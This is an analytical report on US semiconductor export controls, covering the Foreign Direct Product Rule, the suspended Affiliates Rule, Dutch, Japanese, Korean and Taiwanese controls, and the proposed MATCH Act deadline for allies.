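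The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make chips for it in Taiwan. *Foreign Direct Product Rules* describes the product rule aimed at Huawei that BIS added in August 2020. TSMC stopped supplying the company the following month. BIS marks the companies this rule covers with a footnote on the Entity List. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains that officials reused this method in 2022, with a new footnote for Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing, and that they also applied product rules to Russia and Belarus on the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

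The table shows the main steps. The last column uses TIMEWELL's analysis of shipments from Japan, one of the allies with the broadest exemptions.

| Date | Foreign-made goods covered | Buyer or destination | Exempt from Japan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Any product of listed US technology or equipment | Huawei companies with a footnote on the Entity List | No |
| February 2022 | Most goods on the US control list | Russia and Belarus | Yes |
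| October 2022 | AI chips and computers that contain them | China at first, later anywhere | No |
| December 2024 | Advanced chipmaking equipment | China and other arms-embargoed places | Yes |
| December 2024 | A wider range of chipmaking equipment and parts | Chinese chipmakers with a footnote on the Entity List | Yes |

The October 2022 rules covered whole classes of product, including AI chips bound for any buyer in China and foreign-made goods for Chinese supercomputers. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, but Chinese factories kept buying machines made outside the United States. BIS found that many of these machines relied on American technology or contained chips made with American tools.

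The December 2024 rules added another way to meet the product test. A foreign machine now meets it if it contains a chip made with US-designed equipment. This is broader than the zero threshold in the de minimis rule, which applies only to machines containing a chip of US origin. Under the product rule, a Taiwanese or Korean chip is enough, and in practice nearly any chip is, because of BIS's presumption about American tools. The same package brought high-bandwidth memory under the rule for AI chips, a change that mainly affects SK Hynix and Samsung.

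BIS made exemptions to these equipment rules for listed allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of Western Europe, but not South Korea or Taiwan. It reasoned that these governments belong to international export control arrangements and have the power to control the equipment themselves. The European machine in the earlier example is subject to US law because of its €50 chip, but its maker can ship it to China from the Netherlands without a US licence. A subsidiary in Singapore, which is not on the list, would need a licence unless Singapore had equivalent controls. Exporters whose ultimate parent is Chinese do not get the exemption, no matter where they are.

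US law therefore covers AI chips much more completely than the machines that make them. Members of Congress want to narrow this gap with the MATCH Act, which threatens to extend US controls to allies' machines.

In November 2026 BIS extended its authority over chips that have already left the factory. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the owner or operator of a data centre abroad may need a US licence to start renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, even if it obtained the chips lawfully for another purpose. The de minimis rule does not remove this requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS's 2026 rule also kept the worldwide scope of the product rule for AI chips but abolished most of the January 2025 regulation on worldwide chip exports.

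### Subsidiaries of listed companies

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule automatically restricts any company in which one or more listed organisations directly or indirectly own a combined stake of at least 50 percent (BIS, 2025).

Under the Affiliates Rule, a chip factory would be restricted if one listed company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 20 percent, because their shares add up to 50 percent. If the factory owned half of a trading company, the trading company would be restricted too, although the two listed companies' combined economic stake in it would be only a quarter. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that a subsidiary had to meet the most restrictive licence conditions that applied to its listed owners. The rule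 also widened the versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule that depend on Entity List footnotes, so foreign suppliers would have had to check who owned their customers.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). When the year ran out, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the day the first suspension ended, China made a matching two-month extension to its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

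The rule's future now depends as much on trade negotiations as on how often listed companies buy through subsidiaries. The suspension matters less for AI chips, because exporters already need a licence to supply them to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. It matters more for equipment, parts and less advanced chips, which a listed company's half-owned subsidiary may be able to buy without a licence.

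### Allied-owned factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and TSMC makes older types of logic chip in Nanjing. Their factories need American machines and spare parts, which the October 2022 controls could have cut off. The United States at first let the factories keep receiving them, and this permission eventually took the form of "validated end-user" status, which allowed suppliers to ship approved goods without a separate licence each time.

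In 2025 the Commerce Department called this arrangement a loophole and withdrew it. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC's Nanjing factory lost its status shortly after the Samsung and SK Hynix factories. All three companies were to lose the privilege on 31 December 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix obtained annual licences to replace it, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, and DIGITIMES reported that TSMC did too. An annual licence lets a factory keep running, but it limits quantities, and the owner must negotiate again the next year.

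Officials can use licence negotiations to discourage expansion in China. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes SK Hynix's attempt to obtain American machines for unused factory space in Dalian. Its subsidiary Solidigm argued that more production there would help pay for two memory factories in New York State, costing about $45 billion. Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, maintained that the United States did not want more American tools to go to China to expand or upgrade production, but the department had not formally refused the request. A licence to maintain the Dalian factory in 2027 was still under negotiation.

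In this case, the United States could lose a large factory if it refuses the machines, but approving them would add to chipmaking capacity in China. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both Korean companies are increasing their spending on equipment for existing lines in China through 2027. They may be buying while they are still allowed to. Congress seems willing to treat such factories separately, since the chip controls in its annual defence bill leave out foreign-owned factories in China, as 홍 (2026) reports in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*.

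### Compliance by foreign companies

American officials cannot search a Taiwanese foundry as they could one in Arizona. The regulations allow BIS to investigate and make checks abroad, but its staff must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. Most of the work falls to companies, which have to find out whether a product has the link to American technology that brings it under US law. BIS provides a model certificate that a supplier can sign to help with this.

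Sellers also have to know their customers. Most versions of the product rule apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden destination or buyer, which includes having reason to know. This protects a careful seller deceived by a customer, but it also lets a well-disguised front company obtain goods without the seller breaking the rule.

BIS has the most influence over companies that operate in the United States or depend on American goods. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate, which has its main operations in California, agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei after the August 2020 rule. BIS can also cut off a foreign company's access to American goods, so TSMC and Samsung, which depend on American machines, have strong reasons to comply. A Chinese company that has already lost that access has much less to fear from BIS.

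The December 2024 rules show how far legal coverage can exceed practical coverage. They require a licence even for some transfers within China. Read literally, they would require a Chinese toolmaker to get American permission to sell its own machine to a listed Chinese factory if the machine contained a chip made with American equipment. BIS has no obvious way to enforce this requirement.

### Designing out American technology

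Manufacturers can also avoid US law by changing their products. If controlled American parts make up €2.8 million of a €10 million machine, replacing €300,000 worth of them brings the share down to 25 percent, which is just low enough to escape the ordinary de minimis rule. The machine still goes to China, and American suppliers lose those sales.

The product rule is harder to escape because it depends on the factory's equipment as well as the product's parts. A toolmaker would need chips from a factory with no American-designed machines. McGuire estimates that an all-Chinese factory could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which suggests that it could not make AI processors. Toolmakers may have less difficulty, because many of the chips that control valves, motors and sensors in chipmaking equipment do not need to be advanced.

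Under the December 2024 rules, BIS normally reviews applications to supply a footnoted Chinese chipmaker case by case if a foreign product that needs no US licence does the same job. It can then approve a sale that would otherwise go to an exempt competitor.

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

Foreign governments may also reject American jurisdiction altogether. The main precedent concerns a pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European companies were building compressors and turbines for the pipeline, some from American designs. In June 1982 the administration extended the restrictions to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American technology licences,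 even where they had already contracted to deliver it.

The European Community protested that the measures violated international law. The United States claimed authority over companies in Europe because they had American owners or used American technology, while the Europeans held that their own governments had authority over what happened on their territory. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When it did, the United States barred it from receiving American goods and technology. Britain also directed companies to honour their contracts. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to deliver seismic equipment destined for the Soviet Union, ruling that the American ban did not excuse a failure to deliver. Reagan lifted the measures in November, after less than five months, and the Europeans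 completed the pipeline.

The present regulations leave the same conflict open. They state that obeying US export law does not excuse a company from obeying foreign law, or vice versa, so a company that receives contradictory orders has to break one of them. China could create such conflicts too, since it now has a similar rule for foreign-made goods that contain Chinese materials.

Allies have not so far defied American chip controls as European governments defied American sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982. Modern chipmakers need a continuing supply of American machines, parts and repairs, so defiance would harm them more than it harmed a European turbine maker that already had its designs. Allied governments also share some of the American concern about China's military, whereas in 1982 they wanted the gas. And the United States has exempted the countries most able to resist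 from its broadest equipment rules. If it withdrew the exemptions, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to decide whether to let their companies comply.

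## Export controls in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

The United States exempts allied toolmakers on the assumption that their own governments can control the same machines. Those governments mostly can, because each keeps a list of goods that need an export licence and can add to it. They have much less power than BIS over who buys unlisted goods, what the buyers do with them, and who repairs the machines.

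### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Most countries' control lists come from international agreements, and the one that covers chipmaking equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. It replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Its 42 members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan. Members agree to control everything on two common lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

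Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Members cannot veto each other's exports, as they could under CoCom. If the United States refuses a licence, the Netherlands can approve an essentially identical sale the next year and only has to tell the other members within 60 days.

The founding document also rules out a policy aimed at China, because the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states" and must not impede genuine civilian trade. Most of the Chinese factories that buy foreign machines are commercial businesses, so a government that wants to block those sales needs grounds outside the arrangement.

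Changing the list is slow because every member must agree. Members can usually add items only once a year, and a new entry can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 comparison of export control laws. BIS, by contrast, rewrote its chip controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

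Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Members still made small changes in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions revisions to existing entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment, but none on chipmaking.

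### Listing goods without Russia

Governments that agree with each other get around the veto by settling the wording of a new entry informally and then each adding it to their own national list. Officials call this "Wassenaar minus one". WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European officials had discussed either excluding Russia or carrying on without it. Russia is still a member, but in practice they have carried on without it.

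France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists of this kind. But the lists differed in wording and coverage, and an exporter in a country without one could still sell the goods freely. In September 2025 the European Commission therefore added many of the blocked items to the EU list, which binds all 27 member states. The change took effect on 15 November. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) justifies such additions by citing commitments that member states had made, as Wassenaar members, to control further items uniformly.

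This informal method is faster than waiting for Russia, but it depends on officials who know both the technology and their foreign counterparts, and the United States now has fewer of them. In CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, written in spring 2026, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter report that BIS had restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, greatly reduced staff contact with foreign governments, and lost many of its experienced negotiators.

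### What each government can control

A government can require licences for listed goods, for sales to named users, for particular uses of unlisted goods, and for services such as repairs. The table compares these powers. It relies mainly on CSIS and includes later changes for the Netherlands and Taiwan.

| | Listed goods | Named users | Uses of unlisted goods | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Own list, with rules specific to China | Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction, advanced chipmaking in China |
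| Netherlands | EU list plus a national list | None, except through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, some surveillance | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Japan | Own list, including 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
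| South Korea | Own list | Yes, but narrower than the US power | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction, with a separate law on industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Own list, with some rules specific to China | Yes, including Huawei and SMIC since 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction, with separate rules on helping China's chip industry |

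The Netherlands has made the most detailed use of these powers. EU countries share a common control list, but Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state require licences for goods that aren't on it, for reasons of public security or human rights. In June 2023, the Dutch government used Article 9 to control advanced DUV lithography machines and some other equipment, starting on 1 September.

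Lithography machines come under the Dutch rules if they can print small enough features. The regulation calculates the smallest feature as

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The smallest feature they can print is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Similar machines without the water have an aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres. The Dutch threshold is 45 nanometres, so it covers only the immersion machines.

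The regulation also uses overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine can place one pattern on top of another. A lower figure means a more accurate machine. Overlay is important to Chinese factories because they have no EUV machines. To make very fine features with DUV light, they have to print a single layer in several exposures, and misalignment can ruin the chip.

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its controls to two of ASML's less accurate immersion lithography models, the 1970i and 1980i. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* points out that American rules already prevented ASML from selling them to Chinese customers, so the extension mainly changed which government issued the licence. ASML could then deal with its own government, and the Netherlands regained authority over exports from its territory.

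The Netherlands extended its export controls again in April 2025 to cover some equipment for other steps in chipmaking. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) cites growing security risks as the reason. Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* reports that ASML did not expect the extension to affect its business.

When the EU updated its export control list in November 2025, the Dutch government could remove from its national list the entries that the EU now covered. According to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), the most accurate immersion lithography machines are now on the EU list, but those with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres are still only on the Dutch one, along with various machines for cleaning, deposition and inspection.

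Goods on one EU country's national control list can still leave the EU through another member state, because most goods move freely within the EU. Suppose a company sends a Dutch-listed deposition machine to Belgium and then applies to export it to China. Belgium has no Article 9 controls of its own, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), but under Article 10 it can choose to require a licence for anything on another member state's published list. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the latest collection of these lists, from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. The Finnish list includes high-performance AI chips.

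Neither the EU nor its members have an equivalent of the US Entity List. To stop sales of unlisted goods to a particular Chinese chipmaker, they would need to impose sanctions, which requires the agreement of all EU governments.

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July 2023, under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. The new controls covered machines for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection, so they were broader than the first Dutch controls. Japan's published list of foreign organisations of concern covers those connected with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, not chipmakers in general.

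South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but it has made less use of its export laws against China's chip industry. In early 2025 it had no controls on that memory equivalent to the American ones. The United States therefore controlled sales from Korean factories directly, through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and left open an exemption if South Korea adopted similar rules. South Korea does have a law to stop companies from giving away important industrial technology, and has used it many times to block transfers to China. Officials can block transfers to protect Korean companies' competitiveness, without showing a military connection. The law is better suited to protecting manufacturing know-how than to stopping sales of finished memory chips.

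In early 2025, CSIS found that no allied government had publicly restricted sales to named Chinese AI or chip companies. Taiwan changed this in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations. Taiwanese companies now need a permit to export strategic goods to either company. The listing probably had little effect on TSMC, which had already stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US law. It has more effect on Taiwanese suppliers whose products have no link to American technology. It would also stay in force if the United States relaxed its rules.

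None of these governments has a rule comparable to the Foreign Direct Product Rule, so a company may be able to avoid its country's controls by manufacturing somewhere else. In July 2019, for example, Japan began to require individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese companies then moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal, but it defeated much of the purpose of the controls. Moving production of a lithography machine would be much harder, because the machine depends on a large network of specialised suppliers.

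The Dutch and Japanese governments can control goods outside the Wassenaar lists, although Benson and Linafelter claim that they cannot. The Netherlands has done so with immersion machines, and Japan with 23 types of equipment. Benson and Linafelter's related point, that wider controls would need political support at home, is more persuasive.

### The understanding of 2023

The United States announced its October 2022 controls without first getting its allies' agreement. American toolmakers lost sales immediately, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that the Netherlands and Japan would introduce their own controls. Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, describes it as an informal recognition of each country's priorities. The governments did not publish the terms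 of the understanding.

Keeping the agreement informal let the Netherlands and Japan present their controls as national decisions about security, and the controls did not name China. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had nevertheless warned that cooperation with the United States would have consequences. According to Park, some Japanese politicians and business leaders feared that the controls would provoke China and hurt companies that relied on Chinese customers. The Netherlands did not want to be the only EU country exposed to retaliation, and pressed for a common European approach.

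The resulting controls were narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the US Commerce Department, described the gaps to a Senate committee in February 2023. The deal did not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who helped advanced Chinese factories, and it did not cover sales to named companies. It also left out most parts and materials that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking machines. A Japanese company could therefore sell an unlisted component to a Chinese toolmaker when an American competitor could not. Japan did not adopt the American policy of normally refusing a licence, even for listed equipment.

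Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's controls took effect in July, more than nine months after the American rules, and the Dutch controls followed in September, almost eleven months after the American rules. Chinese factories used the time to buy machines. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to Financial Times figures that CSIS cites. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

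### Machines already in China

A chip factory needs spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers to keep its machines running. Cutting off this support would gradually reduce the factory's existing capacity, which stopping sales of new machines does not do. After several years of heavy buying, Chinese factories have a lot of foreign equipment for their suppliers to maintain.

The United States controls servicing as well as the goods involved through its rule on US persons. BIS justified this in 2022 by arguing that support for advanced chipmaking could also support weapons of mass destruction. The allied governments in CSIS's comparison do not interpret their laws this way. The Official Journal of the European Union includes the Netherlands among the countries that restrict technical assistance for unlisted goods, but the Dutch provision concerns only nuclear, chemical and biological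 weapons and the missiles that carry them.

The Dutch national control list covers many of the things an engineer needs to service a controlled machine, including specially designed parts and the software and technology for using it. The list also covers equipment that would let a controlled lithography machine process at least 1 percent more wafers per hour. The Dutch government generally has no power to stop an ASML engineer in Shanghai who only has to adjust a machine, but if a repair needs a specially designed part from the Netherlands, ASML must get a licence before exporting it.

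This difference is still unresolved. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require allies to restrict servicing as well as sales. In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

A servicing ban could reduce Chinese production more in the near term than a ban on new sales. Benson and Linafelter note that China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, depend heavily on ASML equipment. Losing support for that equipment would reduce their output during a worldwide shortage in which memory prices had already risen by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Supporters of a ban want lower Chinese output, but buyers in other countries would also pay more for memory.

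### Equipment sales after the controls

Foreign toolmakers' sales to China rose despite export controls. Gregory Allen of CSIS collected figures for Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from 2016 to 2024, using estimates for 2024. Their combined revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year. Allen also found that ASML and two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and the test equipment maker Advantest, grew faster in China than elsewhere.

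Stockpiling explains part of this growth. The United States had said it would update its controls every year, which gave Chinese factories a reason to buy before the next change. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said Chinese customers would probably buy less while they absorbed the machines they already had. Many of those machines were probably still waiting to be installed. These early purchases make the controls look less costly to toolmakers than they will eventually be.

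Chinese factories could not buy the most advanced machines, so they expanded production of older types of chip, for which they could still legally buy most foreign equipment. Advanced machines went to factories in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. Allen concludes that the controls changed what equipment China bought and where the advanced machines went, but probably not total demand for equipment.

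ASML's more recent figures fit this account, because China's share of its revenue rose after the Dutch controls. Rogowsky puts that share at about 15 percent in the years before the controls, and Benson and Linafelter put it at 27 percent in 2025, compared with about 16 percent for the United States. The share rose even though ASML could no longer freely sell China its most advanced DUV machines and had never been able to sell it EUV machines in any number.

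ASML's growth is poor evidence of backfilling, because no American company makes competing lithography machines. Etching and deposition equipment is a better test, because Tokyo Electron competes there with Lam Research and Applied Materials. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that other countries' equipment exports rose 66 percent, which suggests backfilling. American companies' growing revenue does not contradict this, because in an expanding market they could sell more and still lose customers to competitors.

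American toolmakers also supplied China from their factories abroad. Allen compared the three companies' equipment sales to Chinese customers with all exports of such equipment from the United States to China. If sales were *r* times exports, exports could account for at most 1/*r* of sales, and at least 1 − 1/*r* must have come from elsewhere.

| Year | Sales ÷ US exports | Minimum share supplied from abroad |
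|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2021 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 2024 | 3.1 | 68% |

People in the industry told Allen that companies originally shipped from other countries to avoid controls that applied only to shipments from the United States. In 2020, KLA's chief executive told investors that new rules would affect machines made in California, but the company also had factories in Israel and Singapore. More recently, some Chinese customers have required suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of the work.

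So the early controls moved some manufacturing out of the United States without stopping the sales. Companies may have had other reasons to expand in Asia, such as lower costs and nearby customers, but the ratio rose much faster after 2020 than before.

### Chinese toolmakers and chip production

According to Allen, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 9.6 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought. The investment research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 percent, close to McGuire's 14 percent. Almost all of their machines were for older types of chip.

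Their spending on research grew very quickly from 2015, when China set targets for replacing foreign equipment, and more slowly after 2021. If the controls had been the main cause of China's investment, the fastest growth should have come after October 2022. Growth may have slowed because government and industry were already investing about as much as they could use productively, or because factories spent so much stockpiling foreign machines that they bought fewer Chinese ones. Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries do not publish comparable accounts, so the true total is probably higher.

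Fear of American controls led some companies to act. YMTC, a memory chip maker, began to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full time. No major American controls applied to YMTC yet, but it had seen the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, the year before.

China's progress in making its own chipmaking equipment has been uneven. Its 2015 plan called for a domestic immersion lithography machine before 2025 and an EUV machine before 2030. Benson and Linafelter report that Chinese lithography production still met only about 1 percent of the country's needs in 2026. In December 2025 China told its chip factories to obtain at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, but it gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers to import DUV machines for their factories there.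 China could hardly enforce the requirement for lithography while domestic suppliers made so few machines. Under the same policy, foreign companies could lose many sales of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment, where Chinese suppliers are stronger.

Chinese chipmakers have continued to advance with the equipment they have. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips, and in December 2025 TechInsights found that it had made a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, with a denser process, though one still well short of the 5-nanometre technology that TSMC introduced in 2020. SMIC may not be able to make such chips in large numbers, because factories that use many DUV exposures in place of EUV tend to produce fewer working chips at higher cost.

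How many advanced chips China made in 2026 is hard to establish because SMIC does not publish its output of 7-nanometre wafers. SMIC's share of contract chipmaking revenue is almost as large as Samsung's, but it comes mostly from older products. Huawei's share of AI chips, roughly 6 percent in 2025, is a better indication and suggests that China has not come close to replacing TSMC.

American controls have probably held back some parts of the industry more than others. Allen finds that earlier American controls reversed Chinese progress in flash memory and smartphone chip design, at least for a time. But China advanced quickly in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no export controls, so rapid progress in a controlled industry does not by itself show that the controls caused it. How difficult a technology is to make seems to be a better guide to China's progress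 than how strictly other countries have controlled it.

### Why two CSIS papers disagree

Allen's paper finds little evidence that export controls have harmed foreign toolmakers so far. In another CSIS paper, William Reinsch, Jack Whitney and Matthew Schleich argue that American companies are losing their place in China's supply chains. Chinese factories are "designing out" American tools by planning production lines around machines from Chinese, Japanese or European suppliers.

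Allen looks mainly at revenue, while Reinsch and colleagues are concerned with market share and future orders. In a hypothetical case, Chinese factories raise their spending on equipment from $20 billion to $40 billion, while American companies' share of it falls from 40 to 30 percent. The American companies' sales rise from $8 billion to $12 billion, but they would have reached $16 billion if the companies had kept their share.

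A factory usually chooses its machines when it plans a production line, and then has reasons to keep buying from the same suppliers. If a factory chose a Japanese etching machine in 2024, an American company could lose sales for years, but the loss would barely show in its 2024 accounts, especially while other customers were stockpiling. Allen's figures end too early to rule out such losses.

The papers also differ on what would have happened without controls. Reinsch and colleagues attribute much of the move away from American suppliers to customers' concerns about whether American companies can keep supplying them. Allen argues that China would have tried to replace foreign equipment anyway, so some of the lost sales should not count as a cost of the controls. China's targets from 2015 support Allen's view that it already had this goal, but YMTC's project suggests that American policy affected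 how urgently companies pursued it.

The two papers also had different sponsors. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, funded Allen's. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American equipment companies, funded the other. Applied Materials would benefit directly from looser American controls or tighter foreign ones, which is a reason to check that paper's argument carefully. However, other evidence, including the estimates by Bonnet and colleagues, supports the claim that foreign competitors gained.

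Both papers favour controls that allies share, but they differ on what the United States should do when allies will not go as far as it wants. Reinsch and colleagues would limit further unilateral controls and offer allies incentives to join. Allen thinks partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and few of the benefits, and favours strict enforcement of the rules that cover foreign-made goods and Americans working abroad.

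## The MATCH Act and its deadline for allies

Allied controls on chipmaking equipment have been narrower than the United States wanted, and Congress may soon give the allies a deadline to extend them. On 2 April 2026, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the US House of Representatives. Under the bill, US officials would negotiate with allies for 150 days and then apply American law to equipment from any country without matching controls. A House committee later softened the bill, and a further version is in the annual defence bill.

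### Equipment and factories

Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, BIS and the State Department would have to give Congress a list of equipment and a list of factories.

A machine or component belongs on the equipment list if US law applies or could apply to it and no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba) makes a comparable product in large numbers. Products are compared with the world market leader's, so a Chinese machine that works but is clearly worse does not take its foreign rival off the list. Whatever officials conclude, the list must include every immersion lithography machine, regardless of its overlay accuracy, and certain etching and deposition tools, such as those used to make the vertical connections through stacked memory chips.

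The factory list covers plants that make advanced chips in countries of concern. It also covers any plant that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or the Shanghai foundry Hua Hong has ever owned, as well as Chinese toolmakers and companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms.

The bill would bar listed equipment from all Chinese-owned factories and bar listed factories from receiving anything within reach of US law, even if it was on no control list. An unlisted Japanese cleaning machine, for example, could still go to an unconnected Chinese maker of simple car chips, but not to SMIC. An ASML immersion machine could go to neither. It could go to Samsung's existing factory in China, subject to current licence requirements, because the bill exempts plants that foreign companies already own there.

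The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the committee version, has a shorter factory list. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, and it drops the clause about business partners. It refers to entries on the US control list rather than naming immersion lithography, and it sets aside what appears to be the condition on overlay, so it probably covers the same machines.

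The original bill compares Chinese and foreign products as they stand on the day it becomes law. The committee version leaves out that date, so officials could later remove some equipment from the list if China caught up.

### The diplomatic phase

US officials would start negotiations as soon as the bill became law, asking each "allied supplier country" to stop sales of listed equipment to China and to refuse licences for supplying or servicing the listed factories. On day 150, the officials would have to certify to Congress that every such country had done so, or name those that had not.

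The definition covers any friendly country that makes listed equipment, including components, so it reaches beyond the Netherlands and Japan. Germany would probably count, because Zeiss makes the lenses there for ASML's machines. Singapore and Malaysia could count too, because American toolmakers have factories in both.

Officials could extend the deadline once. They would have to show that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls, and explain what they had done to prevent Chinese stockpiling in the meantime. Chinese factories bought heavily in the months before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 took effect, so stockpiling is a real risk.

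| | Original House bill | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Account to Congress of the negotiations | 90 days | 120 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Deadline with the full extension | 240 days | 300 days |
| Licences to supply listed factories | denial | presumption of denial |
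| Servicing at listed factories | licence required, policy of denial | licence required |
| Expiry | 5 years | 5 years |

A presumption of denial means that officials normally refuse a licence but can make exceptions.

Events in 2023 suggest that 150 days is too short even for willing allies. The Netherlands and Japan reached their understanding with the United States that January. Counting from the end of the month, Japan's controls took more than 150 days to come into force and the Dutch controls took 213. Both countries also only had to add to existing lists. The MATCH Act would require allies to block sales of unlisted goods to particular companies and to control repairs, and Dutch law gives the government almost no power to do either. The Netherlands would need new legislation or unanimous EU sanctions to restrict a Chinese chipmaker by name.

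Allies could instead adopt "other controls" if US officials decided that these had "the same practical effect". The Netherlands, for example, might refuse every licence for the parts and software that Chinese factories need.

### If an ally does not act

For each country that missed the deadline, US officials would have to issue regulations bringing its equipment under American control. The bill sets no separate date for publishing them.

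One method is to claim authority over the foreign machine itself, using BIS's existing tests for American content and technology. BIS currently exempts equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan from its broadest rules, and the committee version suggests removing such exemptions.

The other method is to control American components. ASML's deep ultraviolet light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, and BIS could forbid their use in machines bound for China. Because BIS would then be regulating goods that leave California, this would avoid some of the legal objections that European governments raised in the 1982 pipeline dispute, although the effect on ASML would be much the same.

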